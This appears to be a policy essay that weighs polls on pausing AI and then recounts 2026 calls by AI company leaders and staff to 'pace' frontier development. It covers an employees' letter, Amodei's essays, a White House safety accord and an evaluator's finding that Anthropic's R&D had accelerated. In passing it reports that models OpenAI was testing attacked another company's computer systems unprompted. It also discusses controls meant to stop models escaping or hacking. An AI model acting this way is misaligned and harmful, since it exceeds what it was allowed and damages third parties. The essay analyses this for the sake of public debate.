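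Support for a halt ranges from "very few" people to 68% in polls taken a few weeks apart, too short a time for public opinion to change that much. Most of the difference probably comes from the choices each poll offered. Data for Progress gave voters one bill to accept or reject, so anyone who only wanted AI to slow down had to choose between a pause and the status quo. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer, and it was the most popular. In total, 77% of its respondents wanted to stop or slow AI, not far from the 68% who backed the bill.

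The bill also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who supported only one had no way to say so.

Politico's question is the most useful of the five here because respondents had to choose between lower risk and benefits. They could say that AI was already good enough and developers should pause, or that developers should continue for the sake of "significant benefits", as Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes it. Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

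More Americans saw at least a moderate risk to humanity (63%) than wanted a pause (48%), so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose to pause. Some may have thought the benefits worth the risk, while others may have been unsure or doubted that a pause would work. The phrase "significant benefits" is also vague, since it could mean a cure for cancer or a better search engine, and a respondent might reasonably accept more risk for the cure.

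### What sponsors and wording do

The Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban superintelligence for now, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults shortly before it published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If the same people answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both policies, even though the two are incompatible. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution.

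The order of a survey's questions can also influence the answers. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, lists a question about whether AI could blackmail its users or help people build biological or nuclear weapons just before one about whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Of 2,000 adults, 76% said yes to the second. People who have just been thinking about nuclear weapons are likely to want proof of safety.

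But the sponsor can't be the whole explanation. Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on AI, asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. Comparing the two polls doesn't measure the effect of sponsorship, because the questions differ and a year of worrying news separates them. To measure it, a pollster would have to put each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

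Some wording favours caution without obvious bias, because few people like to choose the option that sounds careless. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither that question nor a similar one in the Reuters poll mentioned disease. In the Reuters poll, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put American leadership first.

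Events also affect poll results. Pollsters asked the September questions while the resignation of an Anthropic researcher was in the news, and 69% of the Reuters sample had followed news of the companies' calls to slow down. Opinions of AI in daily life changed much less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected it to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm, little different from March. Concern continued into October, when 64% of Americans polled by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

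### Why hope and fear don't add up to an answer

Many Americans expect AI to bring both progress and harm. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, funded by the University of Wisconsin–Madison and several foundations. About 66% agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and about 70% agreed that it would have harmful unintended consequences. At least 35% must have agreed with both. We can't tell from their answers whether they would accept the harm to get the progress, or how much harm would be too much.

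Eom and colleagues also asked whether AI's potential benefits affect the morality of creating it. Some 36% agreed that, "given the potential benefits", it would be irresponsible not to create AI, which is close to the benefits argument, and 34% disagreed. In response to the statement that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", 27% agreed and 50% disagreed. However, the survey's definition of AI gave self-driving cars and music recommendations as examples, and someone who is happy with those might still want to stop anyone from building AGI.

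In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits, while 34% thought the reverse, according to The Washington Times (2026). Voters could count anything as a cost, so someone worried about losing a job and someone worried about extinction would give the same answer, though only the second is weighing survival against cures.

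CBS News reports that so few Americans want to stop AI altogether because they hope for medical breakthroughs and want to compete with China. That is plausible, but many people could want both things without that being why they don't want to stop AI. Better evidence would be a survey showing that people who expect cures are less willing to stop AI than people of the same age and politics who don't expect them.

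Medicine is the benefit companies promise most often, yet Americans are wary of AI in their own care. In October, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reported a Pew Research Center finding that 60% would feel uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. Pew got the same figure in a survey of 11,004 adults published in February 2023, which IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023) summarises. AI improved greatly between the two surveys, so better performance alone may not reassure people.

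Three-quarters of respondents to the earlier Pew survey were more concerned that doctors and hospitals would adopt AI before understanding its risks to patients, while 23% were more concerned that they would move too slowly and miss chances to improve patients' health. Only 38% expected AI to lead to better outcomes for patients, so waiting did not seem like much of a loss to many respondents. A patient who dislikes the idea of AI making a diagnosis might still be glad to take a drug that AI had designed.

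### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in 2023. A little over a third said slower progress would be better for humanity's future, and slightly more said faster progress would. Researchers' views may well have changed in the three years since.

The survey is still useful for seeing how wording affects answers, because different groups of researchers got slightly different questions about extinction. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second figure should be no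 higher than the first. It was probably higher because naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

The mean answer to the broader question was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Campaigners can accurately quote either the mean or the median.

The sample can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard, and their average estimate before it began was 50.5%. People worried about extinction are more likely to attend such an event.

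In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody did more to prevent them. The definition of "catastrophic" included $100 billion in damage, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so these estimates can't be used as the extinction risk in Bostrom's formula.

### Consent, and a survey that could measure it

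If people should have a say before anyone risks their lives, polls matter even if respondents know little about AI. In each of the six countries Politico polled (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain), no more than 40% chose to continue for the sake of the benefits, so the companies can't claim that the public has agreed to the risk. But support for a pause barely reached half even where it was highest, so opponents don't have a strong mandate for one. The six countries also have only about 8% of the world's population. People in places with poor hospitals might want cures more urgently, or might doubt that any would reach them.

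Häggström wants consent to come from elections in which AI risk is a central issue, but AI was not a central issue for most American voters in mid-2026. Jain (2026) reports in *NEW POLL* that The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. In that survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

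Distrust may explain part of the public's caution, as Amodei has suggested. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who reject a risk because they distrust the company taking it might accept the same risk from a public laboratory, and a pollster could test that.

The models of acceptable risk depend on people's values as well as on the risk itself, and surveys are a good way to measure those values. Surveys could show how much people care about future generations, how much they value a year of life a century from now, and whether they would give up years of their own lives to make their grandchildren safer. Polls can't measure the risk, because most respondents learned about it from the same news reports. If 63% of people think AI could destroy humanity, that adds almost nothing to what engineers know about whether it will.

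In a method called the standard gamble, health economists describe a treatment that either restores a patient to full health or causes immediate death, then vary the odds until the patient can't decide whether to take it. A pollster could adapt this by telling some people that AGI would cure cancer and others that it would also end ageing, and varying the extinction risk within each group from 0.1% to 50%. The pollster could then compare the risk that half of each group accepted with the limits from Bostrom's formula, about 8% for cancer alone and 97% for ageing. Another version would offer a delay in building AGI and state how many people would die during it. Both versions should include enough people with cancer to report their answers separately.

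## The 2026 attempt to slow down

In the second half of 2026, several of the people who had promised cures began to argue that AI should improve more slowly. They still expected the cures, but now thought some delay would be worth accepting.

### The employees' letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

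On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the letter. By his rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, including Amodei, but only about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

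The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they want to be able to slow down later but "don't want a pause." A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so each waits for the others. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other.

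One OpenAI signatory, who posts as @viemccoy, promised accelerationist followers to remain on "the side of eliminating death and disease" and to fight to stop a pause from lasting forever.

Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft, and especially disliked its opening line about the better future AI could create. Experts disagree, he wrote, about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately, and wouldn't begin the announcement by praising the shorter commute it provided. A supporter of the benefits argument could object that closing a bridge mostly makes people late, whereas delaying a cure kills them. But officials would probably also close a bridge to a hospital if it had a 2% chance of collapsing, and send ambulances another way.

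### Amodei's change of position

Pressure on the companies grew over the next six weeks. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that they were losing control of their technology, "with potentially cataclysmic results". The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter dated 4 September calling for the companies to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He urged researchers who stayed to think about "what the next few years will actually feel like", according to Fortune (2026).

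Amodei (2026) published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He begins by saying he still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and adds that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that "building it too fast is reckless".

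Amodei accepts the first four premises of the benefits argument but denies the fifth, that nothing gained by a delay could outweigh what would be lost by waiting. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the July attack, which convinced him that a similar group of more capable AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

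That damage alone would not justify much delay. Jones used a figure of $10 million for each death prevented. At that rate, $500 billion is worth about 50,000 lives, roughly the number cancer takes in two days. Attacks on hospitals and power grids could also kill people directly, but Amodei's case depends mostly on his expectation that more powerful systems will later make greater damage possible.

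### What an extra year or two could achieve

Amodei thinks that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and that alignment research during that time could greatly reduce the risk. If AGI would end all cancer deaths on arrival, a two-year delay would cause about 20 million more deaths. By the break-even calculation used earlier for a one-year delay, the two-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.24 percentage points. If AGI would end deaths from every cause, the delay would have to lower that chance by about 1.5 points.

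Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. If the chance of extinction is 10%, two years of research would have to remove only about 15% of that risk to justify the delay, even on the most hopeful view of what AGI could cure. He presumably means more than that by "greatly reduce", so his case for a two-year delay is strong on his own assumptions. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and expected AGI to end all deaths would reject it, because even removing the whole risk would not make up for the deaths during the delay.

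He also says that progress "will still seem fast", which is harder to reconcile with his dates. If the critical level is the ability to take over the internet, which he expects in 6 to 12 months, developers would have to spread that progress over 18 to 36 months to gain one or two more years. Models would then improve at a fifth to a half of the pace he expects.

Slowing down for a year or two would presumably delay many of the cures by about as long. Amodei still gives the same 5 to 10 years as in August, and two months after the essay he told investors the cures would take less than a decade. The range is wide enough to include the delay without making it apparent.

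### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei still thinks the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers could have learned little from them about how such behaviour arises. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

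Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause depends on the same idea. One commenter whom thezvi quotes says that a year's pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. He used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers.

Amodei's argument works better for alignment research than for politics. He also wants more time for the public to decide how people should use AI, and that time would have been useful in 2023. The employees complained in their letter that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace AI. Governments could have started work in 2023 on some of these tools, such as ways to check what happens in another country's data centres, even without a model worth studying.

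Amodei's reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown again. In 2028 researchers will probably learn more from that year's models than they can from today's, and someone might then compare the models of 2026 to bacteria. His case for slowing down now holds only if the danger is growing faster than the value of waiting for a better model to study. He believes it is, so his case depends heavily on his forecast for the next 6 to 12 months.

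### The three steps

Amodei proposes three steps, and Anthropic has committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. It will give outside evaluators permanent access to its offices, laptops and tools, similar to the access its own employees have. According to Financial Express, the evaluators can report publicly on risks and incidents, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets.

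In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. For example, once a model could escape from common security measures, its developer would have to show that it was unlikely to escape before the developer could make it more capable. The third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Financial Express lists four such agreements that Amodei considers.

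| Agreement | Amodei's view |
|---|---|
| Ban specific dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Easiest, because such attacks threaten every country |
| Test models for serious risks before release | Countries could agree on standards, but enforcing them would be difficult |
| Limit how fast AI improves itself | Could add safety without giving up too much strategic advantage |
| Substantially slow AI as a whole | Worth discussing, but unlikely soon because cheating would pay |

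A company can take only the first step on its own, and that step does not slow anything down. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He is asking all developers to slow down together and does not offer to let Anthropic fall behind.

### Support from rivals, refusal from Trump

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He wrote that "pacing will be well worth this cost", according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He had not considered waiting in his essays of 2024 and 2025. He also said he would delay OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Demis Hassabis supported the proposal too, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are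 Warning About The Race They Started*.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He later wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that hurried regulation would lose the race to China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for AI, has dismissed the risks as overblown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

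These objections are about national power rather than patients. A cancer drug works no matter which country invents it, so someone who wants AGI mainly for its cures has little reason to care which country builds it first, as long as that country builds it safely and shares the results. Fear of China is a separate argument for speed, which people could make even if AI had no medical uses.

Amodei shares that fear. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft, so that American companies have a longer lead and can use some of it to work on safety. But these measures may make the third step harder. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global rule-making, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

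David Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He is right that no law stops a company from slowing down alone. But competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which is partly why Amodei asks for government support.

Sacks also suspected that the companies feared liability for damage their products might cause. That may be part of their motive, but public warnings also increase the risk of lawsuits. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

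### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* gives its four parts:

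1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and sets up controls to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later.

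The accord's third part resembles Amodei's first step, though an auditor who visits occasionally would see less than an evaluator who works in the building. None of the four parts limits how fast AI improves, so a company could comply with all of them while doubling its pace.

### Whether Anthropic has slowed down

Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. That is the main finding of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published on 5 November. METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data, test scores from unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff.

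They would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, according to a quotation in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. They attribute about 80% of it to AI's help with research, though that figure is also very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A limit on training compute would therefore not have addressed the main cause.

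The public can check little of this. METR accepts no payment for its work, but Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a sensible reason, but outsiders must then trust METR where they most need evidence.

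We can't tell from METR's assessment whether Amodei's essay changed anything, because only the last seven weeks of the work came after the essay and the speed-up had built up over a year. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, finished training another unreleased model in September or October, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This doesn't break a promise, since Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting training. But there is no sign yet that the company has slowed down, and METR found no major obstacle that would slow it in the next 12 months.

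If Anthropic halved its pace, it would return to roughly its speed in 2024 and 2025. It was moving at that speed when Amodei forecast 95% fewer cancer deaths, so a slowdown of that size need not deprive patients of any cure he was promising then.

The doubling also applies only to well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. Infobae notes METR's warning that tests on such tasks may overstate the real improvement. Much of cancer research can't be checked quickly, so patients may gain less from the faster pace than one would expect from the test scores.

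### Critics who want a halt

Some critics think pacing is far too little. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If they left, the companies would lose labour and experience they need, but also the people most likely to object from inside. The threat of leaving weakens as AI does more of the research. METR was told that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet replace them, so the threat still has some force.

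Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate with China. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that this would "let society catch its breath" and adapt to the AI it already has. Patients would keep existing tools, including those that read scans and design drugs, and would lose only what future models might add.

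Amodei rejected a halt again on 30 November, in a second essay on pacing. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

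Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how quickly alignment research can succeed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. For example, to bring a 20% risk down to 5% in two years, researchers would have to halve it each year. If they removed only a tenth of it each year, it would still be about 16% after two years.

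thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy as a whole. Amodei hopes that a successful and careful company will push its rivals to be careful too. But to have that influence Anthropic has to stay near the front, and this pushes its rivals to go faster as well.

Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Its managers would make that judgement. The evaluators he is inviting in can check the work and tell the public if they disagree, but their role doesn't include stopping it.
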